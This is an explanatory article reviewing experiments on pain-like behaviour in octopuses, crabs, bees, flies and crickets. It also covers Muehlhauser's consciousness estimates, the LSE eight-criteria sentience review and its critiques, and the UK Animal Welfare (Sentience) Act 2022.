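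A local anaesthetic is more informative when researchers also look at where the animal directs its behaviour. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* says that when an experimenter brushes acid or caustic soda on one of a prawn's antennae, the prawn grooms and rubs that antenna specifically. Critics complained that nobody had replicated the original experiment, but *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* (2024) has since reported similar behaviour when caustic soda is applied to a prawn's eyestalk. The prawn must have some information about where the stimulus is, but rats without a cerebrum can also locate an injury.

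### An octopus that avoids a place

Withdrawal is especially poor evidence of felt pain in octopuses, because a severed octopus arm still pulls away from a pinch or acid. In 2021 Robyn Crook published a test that depends on much more than the arm. Schnell, Browning and colleagues examine it in detail in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (2026).

Crook used small octopuses and a tank with two end chambers, one patterned with dots and the other with stripes. The experiment ran as follows:

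1. Each octopus explored the tank, and Crook recorded which chamber it preferred.
2. The next day she injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and then confined the octopus in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Other octopuses received salt water.
3. Some octopuses then received lidocaine at the site of the injection and spent 20 minutes in the chamber they had liked less.
4. Several hours later, all of them could choose between the chambers again.

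Each group had seven or eight octopuses. Those injected with acid avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while those given only salt water did not change their preference. Octopuses given lidocaine after acid came to prefer the chamber where they had spent time after receiving the drug. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses first given salt water. The acid-injected octopuses also groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped away some of the skin.

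Crook injected the acid outside the chamber, before confining the octopuses in it, so they had to associate the chamber with the acid's after-effects. Recordings from the nerves between the arm and the brain showed activity for more than half an hour, and lidocaine quickly silenced it. The results rule out a reflex in the arm as the explanation and show that the injury affected what the octopuses learned about a place they could see.

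Those lasting signals may have taught the octopus to avoid the chamber without any feeling. Mason and Lavery raise this objection to place learning in general, since their unconscious subjects can also do Pavlovian learning. But none of those subjects had to learn about a whole visual scene from an injury inflicted elsewhere, so the objection is weaker for the octopus than for an animal that avoids the spot where it was shocked.

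Schnell and colleagues point out that no group received acid followed by salt water in place of lidocaine. With only two chambers to choose from, an octopus that was avoiding the acid chamber would have ended up in the lidocaine chamber anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence of place avoidance and weaker evidence that octopuses value relief. They also note that a local anaesthetic stops nociceptive signals at their source, whereas a preference for a drug that acts in the brain would suggest that the animal wanted to end a feeling.

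### Bees, sugar and hungry flies

Insects, like crabs, will put up with a noxious stimulus for a reward. Gibbons and colleagues tested 41 bumblebees from eight colonies. Each bee could choose between two feeders containing 40% sugar solution and two alternatives, marked with different colours. The alternatives contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% sugar, depending on the group. All the feeders started at room temperature, and the researchers then heated the first pair to 55 °C.

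When all the feeders contained 40% sugar, heating one pair cut its share of feeding from 50% to 30%. Bees accepted the heat more often when the alternatives contained less sugar. Even without heat, bees visited the 40% feeders less as the alternatives got sweeter, but this decline was steeper when the 40% feeders were hot, which is the evidence for a trade-off. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039), so a replication would be welcome.

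Bees can't detect the strength of unscented sugar solution without tasting it. They landed on feeders and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times on the first trip but only 1.09 times on the last, which suggests that they had learned to choose by colour or position. The choice therefore depended on memory, and the sugar could not simply have been numbing the bee's response on contact. The brain must have combined what the bee had learned about heat and sugar. But a brain could do that without feeling, just as a navigation program weighs tolls against travel time.

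Fruit flies show how a control can locate such an effect. In a 2018 experiment described in *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka, 2022), hungry flies jumped away from noxious heat less than fed flies did. Decapitated flies still responded to heat, but hunger no longer reduced the response, so the effect of hunger apparently depends on the head. It also requires particular neurons that run from the head to the nerve cord.

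This method can show that an effect involves the brain, but not that the animal feels anything, and the mechanism could be quite simple. Hunger makes nematode worms worse at detecting threats, for example, and something similar might happen in flies. An animal that is merely worse at detecting a threat is not weighing it against food. The bumblebee experiment is better on this point because it varied the quality of the food instead of the bees' hunger.

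### Insects that tend an injury

Sceptics have long argued that insects feel no pain because they carry on as normal after an injury and don't protect the damaged part. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, point out that this claim rested on anecdotes. In a study of 82 bumblebees, they touched one antenna of some bees with a probe at 65 °C, touched others with an unheated probe, and left the rest untouched.

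In the first two minutes, bees groomed the heated antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and their other antenna for 0.75 seconds. Bees touched with the cold probe showed no clear difference in grooming between the touched and untouched antennae. But over the full 25 minutes of filming, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other, whether or not the probe had been hot.

*Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports a later experiment with a stronger design. Researchers at the University of Sydney gave every cricket all three treatments, so each animal served as its own comparison. The people scoring the videos did not know which treatment they were watching. The team tested 40 males and 40 females in random order, as they explain in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. Compared with the control, heat more than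 doubled a cricket's chance of grooming the treated antenna and roughly quadrupled the time spent grooming it. The probe touched the antenna for five seconds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, but the extra grooming continued well after that.

These experiments refute the claim that insects never tend an injury. They also rule out ordinary cleaning after a touch as the explanation, because the unheated probe had much less effect. Gibbons and colleagues add that the behaviour requires the brain, because signals from a bee's antenna go straight there. This doesn't establish that the bee feels pain, since signals can pass through a brain without producing a feeling.

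The bees kept grooming after the heated probe was removed, whereas rats without a cerebrum stop tending a wound as soon as the noxious stimulus ends. This difference may not indicate felt pain, because heat can leave nociceptors firing after its source has gone. Gibbons and colleagues themselves suggest that the bees stopped grooming after two minutes because nociceptive processing had stopped. If so, the bees behaved much like the rats. Recording from the antennal nerve while an insect grooms would show whether the grooming continues after the signals have ended.

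## Grading the evidence for a whole group of animals

Each of these experiments tested one behaviour in one or two species. A donor deciding whether to fund fish welfare, or a government deciding whether a law should cover crabs, has to combine many such results into a judgement about a whole group. Muehlhauser did this by intuition, while a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) used a written rule.

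### Muehlhauser's probabilities

Muehlhauser found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying, so he couldn't check which animals met a theory's requirements. Instead he compiled a large, admittedly incomplete table of features that might indicate consciousness in a range of species. He then estimated how likely some of these species were to be conscious, using four rough factors: how closely the animal is related to humans, how similar its brain is to a human brain, how sophisticated its behaviour is, and how many neurons it has. His estimates were 60% for rainbow trout, 10% for fruit flies and 7% for Gazami crabs.

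These numbers concern consciousness, not pain specifically, so the figures for pain should if anything be lower.

Muehlhauser calls his probabilities "made-up" and difficult to justify, and says it isn't clear how anyone should act on them. He also describes how unreliable the intuitions behind them can be. When he watched a video of a crab tearing off its own claw, the crab looked "nonchalant" to him, and his first thought was that it couldn't be conscious. He then realised that a crab in agony might look like that. Intuition is probably least reliable for the animals that look and move least like people, which are the ones he gave the lowest probabilities.

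He proposes that someone produce a proper reference work on these features across species, which would fill the gaps in his table. Readers would still have to decide how much each feature counts, and he reports extreme disagreement among experts about which kinds of evidence are informative.

### The LSE review

In 2021, a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch tried a more formal method when Defra, the UK's environment department, asked for an assessment of cephalopods and decapods. The team's report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), drew on over 300 studies.

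They started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991, and found some too narrow and others too easy to meet. One criterion required receptors for opioids, although an invertebrate might regulate its responses to injury with other chemicals. Another required a response "functionally similar to the human response", which a simple reflex could satisfy. Birch and colleagues replaced the list with eight criteria:

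1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers, local anaesthetics and anti-anxiety drugs, change its response to noxious stimuli in a way that fits the easing of pain or distress.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs between a threat and a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain values both on a common scale.
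6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending a wound, in a way that suggests it represents where on its body the harm is.
7. It learns to associate noxious stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid them. Merely becoming more or less reactive to a repeated stimulus does not count.
8. When injured, it shows that it values an analgesic or anaesthetic. It might learn to take the drug, prefer a place where the drug is available, or put the drug ahead of food.

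For each criterion, the team stated how confident they were that a group of animals met it. "Very high" confidence meant that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" meant that they were convinced but some room for doubt remained. "Medium" meant that they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" meant that there was little good evidence either way, so a low rating does not mean that the animals probably fail the criterion. They then counted the criteria rated high or very high:

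| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong |
| 5–6 | Strong |
| 3–4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0–1 | Unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that the animals fail the other criteria |

Birch and colleagues think the law should treat any group of animals that meets five or more of their criteria as sentient. A group that meets three or four may also deserve protection, for example if it has better-studied relatives with stronger evidence. They call the scheme a rule of thumb. They consider some criteria stronger evidence than others. They find it especially compelling when an animal values an analgesic, and think that having nociceptors is only a small part of the case for sentience. But they decided against numerical weights because they thought these would be somewhat arbitrary.

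### Scoring true crabs

True crabs include shore crabs and edible crabs but not hermit crabs. Birch and colleagues rated them as follows:

1. Nociceptors: high. Nobody has conclusively recorded from a nociceptor in any decapod. But blue crabs make several proteins that detect noxious stimuli in other animals, including a relative of a fruit-fly protein called "painless". Flies without that protein stop avoiding noxious heat. Insects, which are close relatives of crustaceans, also have nociceptors.
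2. Integrative brain regions: very high. Crabs have structures called hemiellipsoid bodies that combine information from different senses and are involved in memory. Among 19 decapods that researchers compared, true crabs had the largest for their brain size.
3. Pathways from nociceptors to those regions: low. Other sensory receptors connect to them, so nociceptors plausibly do too, but there is no direct evidence.
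4. Effects of drugs and neurotransmitters: very high. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, cancelled morphine's effect on one species' response to electric shock. The antidepressant fluoxetine removed another species' usual preference for the dark.
5. Motivational trade-offs: low. The relevant experiments were on hermit crabs and crayfish. Barr and Elwood's 2024 experiment on shore crabs in bright light came after the review.
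6. Flexible self-protection: very high. Shore crabs injected with formalin in one claw rubbed it with the other, and put the uninjured claw to the ground about four times as often as the injured one. Edible crabs that had a claw pulled off touched the wound more than crabs induced to shed a claw themselves. The rating relies on five studies together, none fully convincing alone.
7. Associative learning: high. A day after being shocked in a light chamber, crabs were slower to enter it than crabs that had received identical shocks in a dark chamber.
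8. Valuing an analgesic: very low. The team found no evidence either way.

Five ratings are high or very high, so the evidence counts as strong.

The drug criterion requires only that a drug's effect be consistent with pain relief. Birch and colleagues could therefore be very confident that crabs met it without being confident that morphine relieves pain in crabs. They concede that morphine may only make crabs less responsive.

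The evidence on learning was also mixed. When shore crabs that had been shocked in one shelter but not in another were later free to choose between them, 36 went first to the safe shelter and 30 to the other, which is close to chance. The team thought the task was hard enough that failing it was only weak evidence that crabs cannot learn to avoid a shock. That is reasonable, but success would presumably have counted in the crabs' favour.

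### Scores for other groups

Birch and colleagues scored nine other groups in the same way. They published the decapod part as a journal article, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, and Schnell and colleagues updated the cephalopod part in 2026. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the criteria to six orders of insects. The latest scores are:

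| Group | Criteria met | Grade under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 6 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 6 | Strong |
| Squid | 5 | Strong |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |
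| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
| Adult bees, wasps and ants | 3–4 | Substantial |
| Adult butterflies and moths | 3–4 | Substantial |
| Adult crickets and grasshoppers | 3–4 | Substantial |
| Adult beetles | Fewer than 3 | Below substantial |

Some of these grades differ from the descriptions in the papers. Schnell and colleagues call the evidence for squid "substantial", although squid meet five criteria, which would earn "strong" under the 2021 rule. In their earlier manuscript, squid met four. The 2021 review calls the evidence for caridean shrimps "substantial" in its conclusions, although its ratings support only two criteria. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* gives that grade only to the hermit crab group and to clawed lobsters and crayfish.

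Octopuses met seven criteria in 2021, including valuing an analgesic. The manuscript lowers the rating for the analgesic criterion to medium because Crook's experiment was missing a control group. Cuttlefish have risen from four criteria to six, partly because in one experiment young pharaoh cuttlefish injected with acid brushed their arms over the injection site, while those given a sham treatment did not.

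Young cockroaches, young flies and late-stage caterpillars also met three or four criteria. In later experiments, bees and crickets groomed a heated antenna. This behaviour bears directly on the self-protection criterion, so the scores for their orders may be out of date.

Flies now score higher than true crabs. Muehlhauser also put flies slightly above crabs, but he thought both were unlikely to be conscious. New evidence explains only part of the difference between his estimates and the LSE grades, because most of the crab studies on drugs, self-protection and learning had appeared before his 2017 report. A probability also depends on how plausible consciousness seemed before anyone looked at the evidence, whereas an LSE grade describes only the evidence. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 7% needs evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the animal is conscious as if it is not.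 An LSE grade of "strong" does not show whether the evidence meets that threshold.

### What the scores leave out

Neither review of cephalopods and decapods reported with confidence that any group failed a criterion. Where a group did not meet one, the reviewers attributed this to a lack of positive evidence. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues likewise found no good evidence that any insects failed a criterion. The scores therefore depend partly on how much researchers have studied each group. Researchers have studied octopuses and true crabs steadily, but few have tested nautiluses or penaeid shrimps.

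Some animals seem to fail the tests outright. Sponges, for example, have no neurons, so they can't have nociceptors or a brain. Birch and colleagues say that, on current evidence, jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any of the eight criteria, while laboratory rats would meet all of them. In response to the concern that any animal would pass, they say Defra chose cephalopods and decapods because these were plausible candidates.

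Even so, negative results seem to count for little. In one experiment, injured squid never tended their wounds, although they could handle areas close by. Schnell and colleagues report low confidence that squid protect themselves flexibly, but do not say that squid fail this criterion. They suggest that squid may not register where an injury is, because injury makes nociceptors more sensitive on both sides of the body. This could explain why a squid in pain might not guard its wound. But it also suggests that squid don't meet the criterion, which is different from not having been tested.

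Another difficulty is that the evidence comes from very few of the roughly 15,000 species of decapod. Even the score for true crabs combines results from different species, including blue crabs for nociceptors, edible crabs for tending wounds and a South American crab for learning. Birch and colleagues answer that people generalize in the same way about mammals, since much of that evidence comes from laboratory rats. This is a fair point about consistency, but people have other reasons to think that mammals are alike in this respect, including a cortex with the same basic layers. Decapod brains vary much more, and crabs and lobsters seem to combine information in different structures.

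Comstock (2022), in *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*, asks whether only some decapods might feel pain. The evidence for pain is weaker in penaeid shrimps, which people farm in large numbers, and the drugs used in studies of these shrimps may have made them drowsy instead of relieving pain. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, acknowledge that policymakers often apply evidence from a few species to a whole class of animals, for reasons that include precedent and legislative simplicity. Those are reasons to draw a legal boundary in a convenient place, but they don't make it more likely that a penaeid shrimp feels pain.

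Counting criteria also makes the evidence look stronger than it is if the criteria overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal that feels pain is twice as likely to meet each criterion as one that does not. If the criteria are independent, meeting five of them multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32. Someone who started at 7% would then reach

$$\frac{0.07}{0.93} \times 32 \approx 2.4,$$

which is a probability of about 71%. But if a single capacity, such as a brain that combines information well, explains all five results, together they might only double the odds, and the probability would rise to about 13%.

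Some of the criteria overlap. Birch and colleagues worded the criteria on trade-offs and self-protection to pick out behaviour that needs central, integrative processing, which is close to what the criterion on brain regions measures. They also treated a single octopus experiment by Crook as relevant to drug effects, trade-offs and valuing an analgesic, and used her nerve recordings as evidence of pathways to the brain. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has examined which criteria contribute most to the strength of the evidence. Schnell and colleagues say they kept the list short to avoid counting similar behaviours twice. An earlier list by Sneddon and colleagues had separate entries for taking an analgesic and for accepting a drawback to get one, which the LSE list merges.

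It is also unclear how well the criteria indicate feeling. The neurobiologist Edgar Walters argues that most proposed criteria have no necessary link to the unpleasantness of pain. He thinks the best evidence is learned aversion to things associated with a noxious experience, together with learned preferences of the kind Crook tested. Woodruff (2022), in *Sentience in decapods*, sees problems with using four of the criteria as evidence that decapods are sentient, especially if the aim is to change public opinion and policy.

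Learning is an example of the problem. Birch and colleagues discuss an old claim that shore crabs with surgically disconnected brains could learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks. They admit that the claim would cast doubt on the learning criterion if it were reliable, but dismiss it because the experimenters left 40% of the data out of their analysis. However, Mason and Lavery point out that rats with severed spinal cords learn much the same thing. The doubt therefore does not depend on the crabs. Birch and colleagues could answer that they were looking for a new behaviour, whereas the rats only adjust an existing reflex.

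In *Decapod sentience*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2022) support the scheme overall but object that it counts Pavlovian learning as a marker of sentience. Schnell and colleagues have since tightened that criterion, so that an animal no longer meets it by associating a noxious stimulus with a single signal that overlaps it in time. Walter Veit would add a ninth criterion for the complexity of an animal's life history.

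In their response, *Animal sentience research*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) report that most commentaries broadly supported the approach. They stress that a framework for summing up existing evidence differs from a plan for future research. That is a good answer to critics who want new kinds of test, but a weaker one to the worry about overlap, because overlap affects how to sum up existing evidence.

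### From scores to UK law

On 19 November 2021 the UK government confirmed that it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

The Act covers nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, although each met only one criterion. Birch and colleagues had recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods. They argued that a law covering true crabs but not lobsters would confuse people and would depend on which species scientists happened to have studied. They also thought the difference between octopuses and true crabs was too small to justify protecting only octopuses.

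Adult flies and cockroaches meet six criteria, so they would qualify by the same reasoning. But Defra had asked only about cephalopods and decapods, because people were already debating whether welfare law should include them, and the insect review came out after the Act had passed. Insects were therefore not left out because of a finding that they lack sentience, and ministers can add other invertebrates to the Act later.

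A score alone is not enough to decide how much protection an animal should get. Montemayor suggests in *Distinguishing epistemic and moral grounds for legal protection* that meeting some of the criteria may be enough for certain kinds of welfare protection, while meeting all of them would clearly justify substantial legal protection. Browning, Burn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* that the evidence is incomplete and that researchers still disagree about how to interpret it. Parliament nevertheless considered it enough for protection.

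The 2022 Act offers limited protection. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers have given proper regard to animals' welfare when making policy, but it does not ban any method of killing crabs or lobsters. At the time of the LSE review, English rules already required people to kill such animals without avoidable pain, distress or suffering, but it was unclear which methods met that standard. Birch and colleagues recommended banning the boiling of live decapods wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animal has first been effectively stunned. Recordings from lobsters had shown intense nervous system activity for up to two and a half minutes after the animals went into boiling water.
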